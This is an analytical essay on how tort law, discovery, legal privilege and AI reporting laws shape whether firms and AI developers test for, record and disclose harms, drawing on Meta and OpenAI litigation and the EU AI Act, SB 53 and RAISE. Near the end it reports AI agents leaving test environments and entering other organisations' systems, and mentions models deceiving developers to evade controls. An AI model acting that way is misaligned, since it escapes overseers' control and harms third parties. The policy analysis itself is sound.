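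In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure can leave society better or worse off. The case for voluntary disclosure rests entirely on favorable results, since firms hide the unfavorable ones. Firms tend to conceal evidence of harm under the voluntary rule, whereas under the compulsory rule they tend not to collect it, which is harder to remedy.

However, a major limitation of the model is that firms cannot make a product safer after learning that it is dangerous, so information affects only the price and who buys. In practice, society often wants a test mainly so that the product can be repaired, and in the example, repair is also most of the cost the firm hopes to avoid.

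Economists also cite Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) for the warning that disclosure rules can reduce testing, but Shavell favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. He finds that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, because sellers will pay for tests that cost more than they are worth to society. Some of the testing that a disclosure rule discourages may therefore be no loss to society.

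That conclusion depends on seller and buyer starting out equally ignorant. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that underground water threatens the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and early repairs would limit the damage. If the law requires owners to disclose the surveyor's findings, those with the strongest suspicions, who most need to investigate, avoid hiring one so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. An AI developer whose staff have already seen worrying conversations is in a similar position. Even so, compulsory disclosure is the better rule in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. Voluntary disclosure is better only under further conditions, such as when some sellers face much higher investigation costs than others.

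Heavier penalties for hiding results can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) models a seller who discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas 2016) finds that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news crowds out the disclosure of good news, because people who expect firms to admit their problems take silence as a good sign.

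In all of these models, the firm decides whether to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should require them to disclose the results. Real testing rules control much less. US bicycle makers had to test brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not with anyone heavier, and did not have to test how long the cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that simple pass-or-fail tests will dominate if the rule lets the seller choose the test. A law that made AI developers report what they know, without saying what they must find out, could still leave some hazards untested and let developers choose simple pass-or-fail tests for the rest.

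### Wagner's case against tort law

Wendy Wagner, a US law professor, argues that tort law, under which people sue for injuries, discourages firms from testing slow-acting products, even though a firm that finds a danger early can avoid paying for it later. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) describes two effects, "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge", which correspond to a low q and a high K in the calculation.

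The immunity comes from the rules on causation, which require someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical to produce research showing that the chemical can cause such an illness. Wagner divides the missing research into two kinds. Some of it is practically impossible. A laboratory would need about six million rodents, for example, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. The rest is missing only because nobody paid for basic tests. Courts make the victim bear the consequences of both, although the manufacturer could have run the basic tests more cheaply than anyone else. Government laboratories fill little of the gap. By 1987 they had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years.

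A firm that voluntarily runs a moderately good testing programme can be worse off in court than one that does no testing. Some US states protect a manufacturer whose research matched the best scientific knowledge of the time, but others do not, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the protection and its own unfavourable results become evidence against it.

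Wagner criticises earlier economists, including Steven Shavell, for overlooking this problem. They had argued that strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, would lead firms to investigate properly. That holds only if victims can prove their case from other sources. Polinsky and Shavell later found that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability because buyers expect full compensation, but this result has the same weakness.

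Wagner's evidence is that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. More data existed where US law required more testing. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, found enough data for at least a partial assessment of 94 percent of pesticides and 92 percent of drugs, but only about 10 percent of largely unregulated chemicals. The comparison suggests that legal requirements increase testing, although makers of drugs and pesticides also need to know what their products do to living things to sell them. It does not isolate the effect of lawsuits, since firms might have skipped the tests just to save money. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the size of the effect is unknown because, as Wagner acknowledges, nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms.

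Wagner's argument excludes injuries that appear immediately and rare diseases that point to a single cause, because victims can prove those more easily. When an AI system deletes a customer's files, the customer knows at once and can show what happened. But if months of talking to a chatbot make someone's depression worse, a court will hear about many other possible causes, and q may be very low.

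### What pushes firms towards testing

Courts recognise a manufacturer's duty to test. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer has the status of an expert, must keep up with scientific knowledge and must test its product. According to a lawyer's reading of an earlier case, Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool, which Wagner cites, a manufacturer can breach this duty by running almost no tests, leaving out a reasonable test that would have found the defect, checking too few items, or ignoring how people really use and misuse the product.

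Wagner argues that the duty defeats itself, because victims must still prove that the product injured them, and the missing test would have been their evidence. The calculation suggests that the duty can still matter in borderline cases. If courts punished an untested firm as heavily as one that knew, L would rise from 50 to 120 and not testing would cost 7.2, slightly more than testing. But if q then fell from 0.3 to 0.2, not testing would cost 4.8 and the firm would again skip the test.

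Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat some ignorant defendants as if they had known. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. In product cases, the doctrine matters mainly for claims that require actual knowledge, such as fraud, because negligence usually requires only that the manufacturer should have known.

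The doctrine probably would not apply to the firm in the example, since a 20 percent chance of harm does not amount to a strong belief. It better fits a company whose researchers report a serious problem and whose managers then cancel the follow-up study to avoid confirming it. The doctrine might also lead managers to discourage such reports, and it does not help victims prove that the product injured them.

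Concern for its reputation can lead a firm to test even without the threat of a lawsuit. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. If exposure would cost the firm in the example another 100 in lost sales, and the chance of the harm coming out were still 30 percent, not testing would cost it 9 and the firm would test. But customers can punish a firm only for a harm they hear about and blame on it, so reputation gives firms the least reason to test for the slow, untraceable harms that are also hard to prove in court. Publicity can also discourage research, as Meta's executives found when the company's own studies leaked.

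Competitors have a reason to look for faults that a manufacturer ignores. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, describe firms that test rivals' products, hoping to get them blocked from sale. Such testing works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors, each with a strong brand and high quality, but it requires a standard that the product could violate and a harm that outsiders can detect. AI developers can question each other's chatbots, but they are outsiders too and cannot see users' conversations.

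The most dependable incentive to test is probably that it finds faults early. In the chemical industry, according to Wagner, more than 70 percent of development time comes after a firm has settled on a product but before it goes on sale, so a test at the start can prevent years of wasted work. Late discoveries were expensive, with bans that followed delayed regulatory action costing from $165 million for plastic drinks bottles to $612 million for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals.

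In the example, if a fix costs 5 before launch, testing costs 2, and the firm tests even though victims could rarely prove anything. After launch, the fix costs 30 and testing costs 7, and the same firm under the same law stops testing. Thorough testing before release is therefore weak evidence that a firm will study the harms that appear after release.

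## How lawsuits and legal privilege affect what firms record

Wagner argues that a firm is penalized for what it knows, because a court can obtain its test results and show them to a jury. Lawyers therefore advise staff on what to write down, whom to send it to and how long to keep it. Most of this advice is lawful, but it affects how much evidence of harm exists by the time anyone sues.

### How discovery reaches internal records

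In discovery, each side can demand almost anything a company stores, such as draft reports, slides, chat messages, databases and logs, and can question witnesses under oath. A judge can refuse a request that would cost far more than the evidence is worth, and can decide how far back a search must go. In one case, plaintiffs argued that TikTok used components from earlier platforms, and the court allowed discovery back to January 2016, about a year before TikTok's launch (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025). Someone suing over an AI model could use the same argument to seek tests of its predecessors.

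Companies often hand over sensitive documents under a confidentiality order, so the public sees them only if the court later unseals them. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes records from The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In one, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Lawyers worry about what employees write because messages like this one strongly support the other side's case.

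Discovery covers what a firm already has, so the other side generally cannot make the firm run a new study. Opposing lawyers can ask a witness why the firm never did one, but the witness may decline to answer if the reason was legal advice.

### When a firm must keep its records

A firm's duty to preserve evidence begins when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. A letter threatening to sue is a typical trigger. The firm must then suspend routine deletion of relevant records, usually by sending staff an instruction called a litigation hold.

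*An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal rule on electronic records, which lets a court impose sanctions if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information it should have kept, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. For the harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume the lost records were unfavourable, the judge must find the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

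The rule does not apply to records a firm never made, because they were not lost. A developer can therefore face much more legal risk for deleting a log of users' conversations after a complaint than for never keeping one, and a cautious lawyer might reasonably point this out before the product launches.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege covers a confidential communication with a lawyer only if the lawyer is acting as a lawyer and the purpose is to get or give legal advice. Whoever claims the privilege has to prove that it applies. The privilege can also cover messages in which one employee tells another what a lawyer said. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for an expected lawsuit.

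Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that a chatbot failed 40 of 1,000 tests, the engineer does not have to reveal that conversation, but still has to answer truthfully if someone asks how many tests the chatbot failed.

The protection also disappears under the crime-fraud exception if a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. A judge can read the disputed documents in private to decide whether the exception applies.

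### A firm's choices

One response is to write less down. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends advice about what to put in writing as routine. It cites a guide for company lawyers, "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell", which recommends labelling opinions as opinions and warns that a note saying "this is negligence" can become a "smoking gun". Another manual it cites recommends telling managers to stop writing memos about a dispute.

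Some of this advice makes records more accurate, because it keeps one employee's guess from being read as the company's conclusion. But the discovery of many harms begins with an employee's guess. Staff who have learned not to write guesses down will find it harder to propose a study to check them, and an investigator will find fewer signs that anyone raised the question.

A firm can also route its research through lawyers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) that privilege protected a defence contractor's internal investigation. An AI developer could try having its lawyers commission a red-teaming exercise so that they can advise on legal risk. This might not work, because courts look at the purpose of a communication as well as who took part. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *In re Express Scripts* (2025), the Chamber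 asked a different appeals court to protect compliance audits by in-house lawyers, but the court declined to step in.

A firm can lawfully shorten its retention period for records if it cannot yet foresee a lawsuit and no other record-keeping rule forbids the change. An investigator should therefore find out when the firm made the change and what complaints it had received by then.

The remaining option is to study the harm and accept that opponents may read the results. This can help in court, because a firm that looked for a problem and fixed it can show that it took care. It also carries risks, which are greatest when the product has already hurt people. Suppose the firm in the earlier invented example also faces claims for past injuries worth $50 million. If the product is harmful, those victims have a 30 percent chance of proving it without a test, so the firm can expect to pay them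 $15 million. With the firm's own results, they would win the full $50 million, which is $35 million more. The chance that the product is harmful is 20 percent, so these claims add 0.2 × $35 million, or $7 million, to the expected cost of testing, doubling it to $14 million.

If the results were privileged, the firm would avoid the extra $7 million, which is a reasonable argument for protecting some internal investigations. However, the firm would save that money at the expense of people it had injured. In the example, it still would not test, because testing would cost $7 million and not testing only $3 million.

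### Four documents from Meta

The best public evidence of how lawyers influence research comes from four documents containing messages between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023. By then, Meta already faced the combined federal lawsuits in California over social media and teenagers' mental health. Meta gave the documents to the District of Columbia, which was suing it separately under a consumer protection law. In 2025 the District pointed out that the documents might contain legal advice, and Meta took them back, claiming privilege.

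The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, which Judge Yvonne Williams signed on 23 October 2025, describes four Meta documents. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research.

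Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up its privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried research. But she agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District of Columbia, the exception also covers other serious misconduct, and the District needed to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability while a related case was under way. She expressly did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct.

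Meta disagreed with the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) quotes the company as saying that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. The Chamber complains that she also refused to look at new evidence from Meta.

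A week later, a federal judge in California refused to apply the exception to the same four documents. Meta had provided sworn statements from employees that they had not destroyed evidence. The judge found that researchers had discussed changing the proposal for one study, called MYST, but had not changed it. The lawyers' suggestions led to changes in the slides, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. Berman explains that the judge saw no destruction of evidence as long as Meta produced the versions from before and after the advice, and left the plaintiffs free to try again if it did not.

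The two judges applied different law, and federal courts in California also require stronger proof than probable cause. The California judge was more convincing on whether anyone had destroyed evidence, because he had more information and the old drafts still existed. But comparing drafts works only for research that someone has begun to write up. If a lawyer persuades a team not to start a study, there will be no results to compare, and the only record may be a short proposal.

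In a ruling quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a California state court in Los Angeles held on 15 January 2026 that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, provided that nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs suing Meta could tell the jury what the company had and had not studied, but could not use privileged messages to show why. Under this ruling, an outsider can establish a gap in the research but may never see the best evidence of whether it was deliberate.

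Meta asked the District of Columbia's highest court to overturn Williams's orders, and the court declined in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Because that standard is very hard for Meta to meet, the refusal does not mean that the appeal judges would have ruled as Williams did.

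### When lawyers comment on research

A lawyer's comments on research may not count as legal advice. This was disputed in August 2026, during a trial in which four states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risk of teenagers becoming addicted to its platforms. The states wanted Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that those conversations were privileged.

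The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to bar the testimony outright and said she would rule on each communication separately. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and "not protected". She also said that even if a conversation was privileged, a researcher could describe what a report had contained before a lawyer asked for changes. But she ruled that one document was protected because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the case concerned Facebook and Instagram.

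Her approach would give investigators much more than the Los Angeles ruling does. If a lawyer's comments on a study are business advice, the messages explaining why a firm narrowed or cancelled the study may be open to discovery. But these were remarks at a hearing about one witness, and other courts may not follow them.

Labelling a message as privileged does not make it privileged. The following month, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents, after the plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* describes one of their examples, Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may have been a joke, but the order to review so many claims suggests the judge took the complaint seriously.

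### Could a wider exception make firms record less?

The Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, supported Meta's appeal. They argued that Williams's standard was too vague, because almost any advice on reducing legal risk could be said to "obfuscate" liability. They said companies unsure whether their conversations with lawyers would stay private might seek less legal advice and censor their own records more aggressively. Plaintiffs, they added, could use disputes over privilege to press companies into settling.

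The concern about vagueness is fair, because a lawyer who tells a researcher not to call a tentative result "proof" makes the company harder to sue but may also make the report more accurate. Williams relied heavily on the fact that a related lawsuit was already under way. This limits her ruling less than it might seem to, since large companies nearly always face some lawsuit.

The Chamber's prediction about what companies would do is harder to assess because the Chamber offers no measurements. Companies might well write less if they feared losing privilege, but being confident of keeping it lets them have lawyers steer research away from questions about harm without having to explain why. A narrower rule could protect advice about what the law requires and how to describe findings accurately, while allowing discovery of instructions to drop a question because the answer might help an opponent.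 Judges would still have to assess individually any conversations that contain both.

### The ChatGPT logs

The largest fights over AI developers' records have so far come from copyright lawsuits. News publishers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The requirement to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

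OpenAI's privacy objection deserves weight. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and they expect deleted conversations to be gone. Removing names may not protect them if the text itself reveals who wrote it. Wang answered that the sample was a tiny share of the logs, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a confidentiality order restricted who could read the sample. These safeguards reduce the risk from handing over a sample, but they do little for users whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep on its own servers.

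In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of their account. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million. But an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified that before the lawsuit the company had gathered about 78 million anonymised conversations to study possible copyright infringement. Soon after the suit began, it also allegedly built a filter that detected and counted copied text in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had maintained that it could not search its training data and that searching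 the logs would be burdensome and would threaten users' privacy.

These are one side's allegations. If true, they describe concealment and destruction of evidence more than non-collection. They would also weaken any claim that privacy or cost prevented OpenAI from preparing conversations for a study of harm, although software can recognise copied text much more easily than a user's deteriorating mental health.

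### Conversations with no log and tests under privilege

Under a zero-retention contract, a developer processes a business customer's prompts and the model's answers without storing them afterwards. OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect customers with these contracts. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want them, so offering one is weak evidence that a developer wants to avoid knowing about harm. The contracts can still prevent anyone from studying the conversations later. An investigator should therefore ask how much of a model's use they cover, and whether the developer counts dangerous exchanges as they happen, which it could do without keeping the text.

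Safety tests that lawyers commission are harder to detect. A developer could leave them out of the system card, and in a lawsuit they might appear only in the privilege log, the list of documents a party withholds. None of the Meta or OpenAI disputes described here concerned a safety test of an AI model, so they do not show whether developers use privilege in this way. An investigator can ask a developer whether its lawyers commissioned any safety tests, who received the results and whether engineers used them to change the model. If they did, the developer will find it harder to argue that the tests were only for legal advice.

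## How reporting laws affect what developers test and log

Courts usually see a developer's records only after someone has sued. Reporting laws make a developer tell an authority or the public about risks and incidents without waiting for a lawsuit. How much new evidence these laws produce depends on which duties they contain:

- A duty to report makes a developer pass on what it already knows.
- A duty to publish makes it describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it has.
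- A duty to test makes it look for a harm, whether or not anyone has found one yet.

A law that requires developers to report known safety problems, but not to test for them, can discourage testing. Suppose developers had to report, within 15 days, every security hole they knew their coding assistant had written into a customer's software. Two firms sell equally good assistants. One checks 10,000 pieces of code a month, finds 40 holes and files 40 reports, which customers' lawyers can later demand. The other complies with the law without checking any code, because it knows of no holes to report. Judged by the reports alone, the second firm's assistant would look safer.

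Economic models of compulsory disclosure predict that firms will test less if they must publish their results but don't have to test. A duty to publish would help if it required firms to report how many pieces of code they had checked, because a firm that had checked none would have to disclose that. A duty to test would make that firm check some.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* predicts the opposite effect. It argues that having to report evaluation results could deter developers from rushing ahead at the expense of safety, because outsiders would scrutinise their claims. Both predictions can be right. Scrutiny encourages good testing when readers can tell that a test is missing from a report, which nobody could do under the invented law.

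### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale.

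The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Because the duty covers "possible" risks, a developer cannot escape it by saying that nobody has found a risk yet. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the accompanying duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay," relevant information about serious incidents.

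A voluntary code of practice gives developers one accepted way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, whose drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must identify and analyse four risks for every model the code covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers compile their own list of other risks and decide which are systemic. The code gives risks to public mental health as an example, but a developer that concludes they are not systemic has no further duty under the code to test for them.

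The code also normally requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model, in addition to the developer's own tests, unless the model is similar to an earlier one that counts as safe. If the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few rules count a missing test against a developer in this way, although the developer itself judges how much the missing test matters.

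Signatories to the code agree to track information relevant to incidents beforehand, because it may have been "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of an incident. They also agree to keep incident records for at least five years and descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. An incident report must also state what information the developer does not yet have, so the authorities could learn that a log is missing. But the code offers most monitoring methods, including privacy-preserving logs, only as examples, and act legal interprets the reporting duty as a duty "to report what is known, not to know the unknowable immediately".

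The deadline for a first report is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that monitors badly therefore gets more time, or never has to report, unless the authorities can show that it broke its separate duty to monitor.

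Those authorities are mainly the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 aimed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, not Article 55. Staffing may constrain the office more than its legal powers do. When the code came out, the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

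Two uncertainties in the Act could leave incidents unreported. According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, and industry has criticised the terms as vague. The list does not include breaking into another company's computers, although the code sets a deadline for reporting it.

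It is also unclear whether developers must report incidents involving models still in the laboratory. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Yet the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a report when the "development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A developer could read the exclusion as covering the period when it does most of its severe-risk testing.

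### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to report and publish information. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main publishing duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning certain risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also summarise the results of their assessments when they release a model.

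SB 53 in effect requires developers to test whatever they have promised to test. A detailed framework creates more ways to break the law than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising little. For models that a developer uses internally, the law requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk", and a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer does not break this ban by saying nothing about a risk it never examined.

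Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers certain injuries and catastrophic harms. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An incident in which an agent entered another company's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify.

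SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, covers everyday use. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which creates a narrow duty to collect safety data.

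The yearly count will be hard to interpret, because an operator will report few referrals if few of its users are in distress or if its software misses most of those who are. The count also won't cover what happened to users after the referral, or whether the chatbot had made them worse. It will still be useful for one purpose, because an operator that has reported thousands of referrals can't later claim it didn't know its users were talking about suicide.

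New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which the governor's office described as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. In the legislature's version, the deadline also ran from when a developer learned enough to have a "reasonable belief" that there had been an incident. That wording is harder to evade, because a developer can put off making a determination.

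| Law | What triggers a report | Does an untested risk trigger anything? | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | Yes, if the risk is systemic | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office; independent evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only if the developer's own framework covers it | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
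| California SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Only suicidal thoughts | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater | Injured users, by suing |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Only if the developer's own framework covers it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general; a new state office |

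The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue could lose 0.2 percent of it for one violation in California. In the EU it could lose about 3 percent, and the gap widens as revenue grows. Outsiders will also see little of what developers report in California, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

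Federal action could displace these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard. The order also called for a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, so SB 243's protections for minors would be more likely to survive than SB 53. The order cannot itself displace a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. A national standard that contained only duties to report and publish would have the same main weakness as the state laws.

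### What chemicals and medicines show

The Toxic Substances Control Act let companies leave existing chemicals untested, but it included a strong duty to report. Under section 8(e), a company that "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately inform the EPA. A worrying animal study is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. This threshold is lower than in the AI incident rules, most of which apply only after some harm or breach. But the duty doesn't apply to a company that never ran the study, because it has not obtained any information.

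Many companies did not report what they had, either. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap the penalties of companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted, and companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The response suggests that limiting the penalty for late reporting can bring out a great deal of evidence. It also shows that companies had concealed evidence on a large scale for years despite a duty to report it. In 2005 DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty over allegations that included not reporting 1981 evidence that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

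Neither these episodes nor the 1998 count of untested chemicals can show how many studies companies avoided because they would have had to report the results.

Medicines come under all three duties. A US company must run clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, and the regulator can order further studies afterwards. The company must also report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 calendar days of hearing about them, "whether or not considered drug related". It therefore can't use uncertainty about the cause of a death as a reason not to report it. That excuse matters for AI, because a chatbot developer can reasonably say that it doesn't know whether the chatbot contributed to a user's suicide.

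The rule for medicines has drawbacks. US regulators receive well over a million reports a year, and many describe events that the drug did not cause. Patients and doctors also leave many real reactions unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. Reports can therefore alert a regulator to a problem, but they rarely show how common it is. The trials do more to show that, and the AI laws have no close equivalent to them for harms to ordinary users.

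### Does disclosure bring punishment?

The EU's rules face their first serious test after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies in December, and that these could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

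A lawyer at another developer might well conclude that disclosure is unwise, because the two companies that came forward are the two that reportedly face formal investigations. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before sending formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI's further disclosures also revealed more damaging facts. Its own technical report showed that it had seen models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

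The industry makes a general version of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing information triggers reporting obligations. It also proposes leaving near misses mainly to voluntary channels. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but its prediction about incentives is plausible. The trouble with its proposal is that near misses are often the earliest evidence of a danger, and a voluntary channel gives a developer no reason to log them if it would rather not know.

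The case that silence would cost more rests on the chance of exposure. Let f be the expected fine after a disclosure, s the extra penalty for having hidden the incident, and d the chance that outsiders find out. On fines alone, silence is cheaper only if

d × (f + s) < f

If f is €50 million and s is €150 million, staying silent is cheaper than reporting only when d, the chance of detection, is below 25 percent. An agent that enters another company's systems can leave traces in that company's logs, which puts d well above zero and perhaps far above 25 percent. If the agent never leaves the developer's own machines, d may depend on whether an employee speaks up. d also falls if the developer keeps no log of what its agents do.

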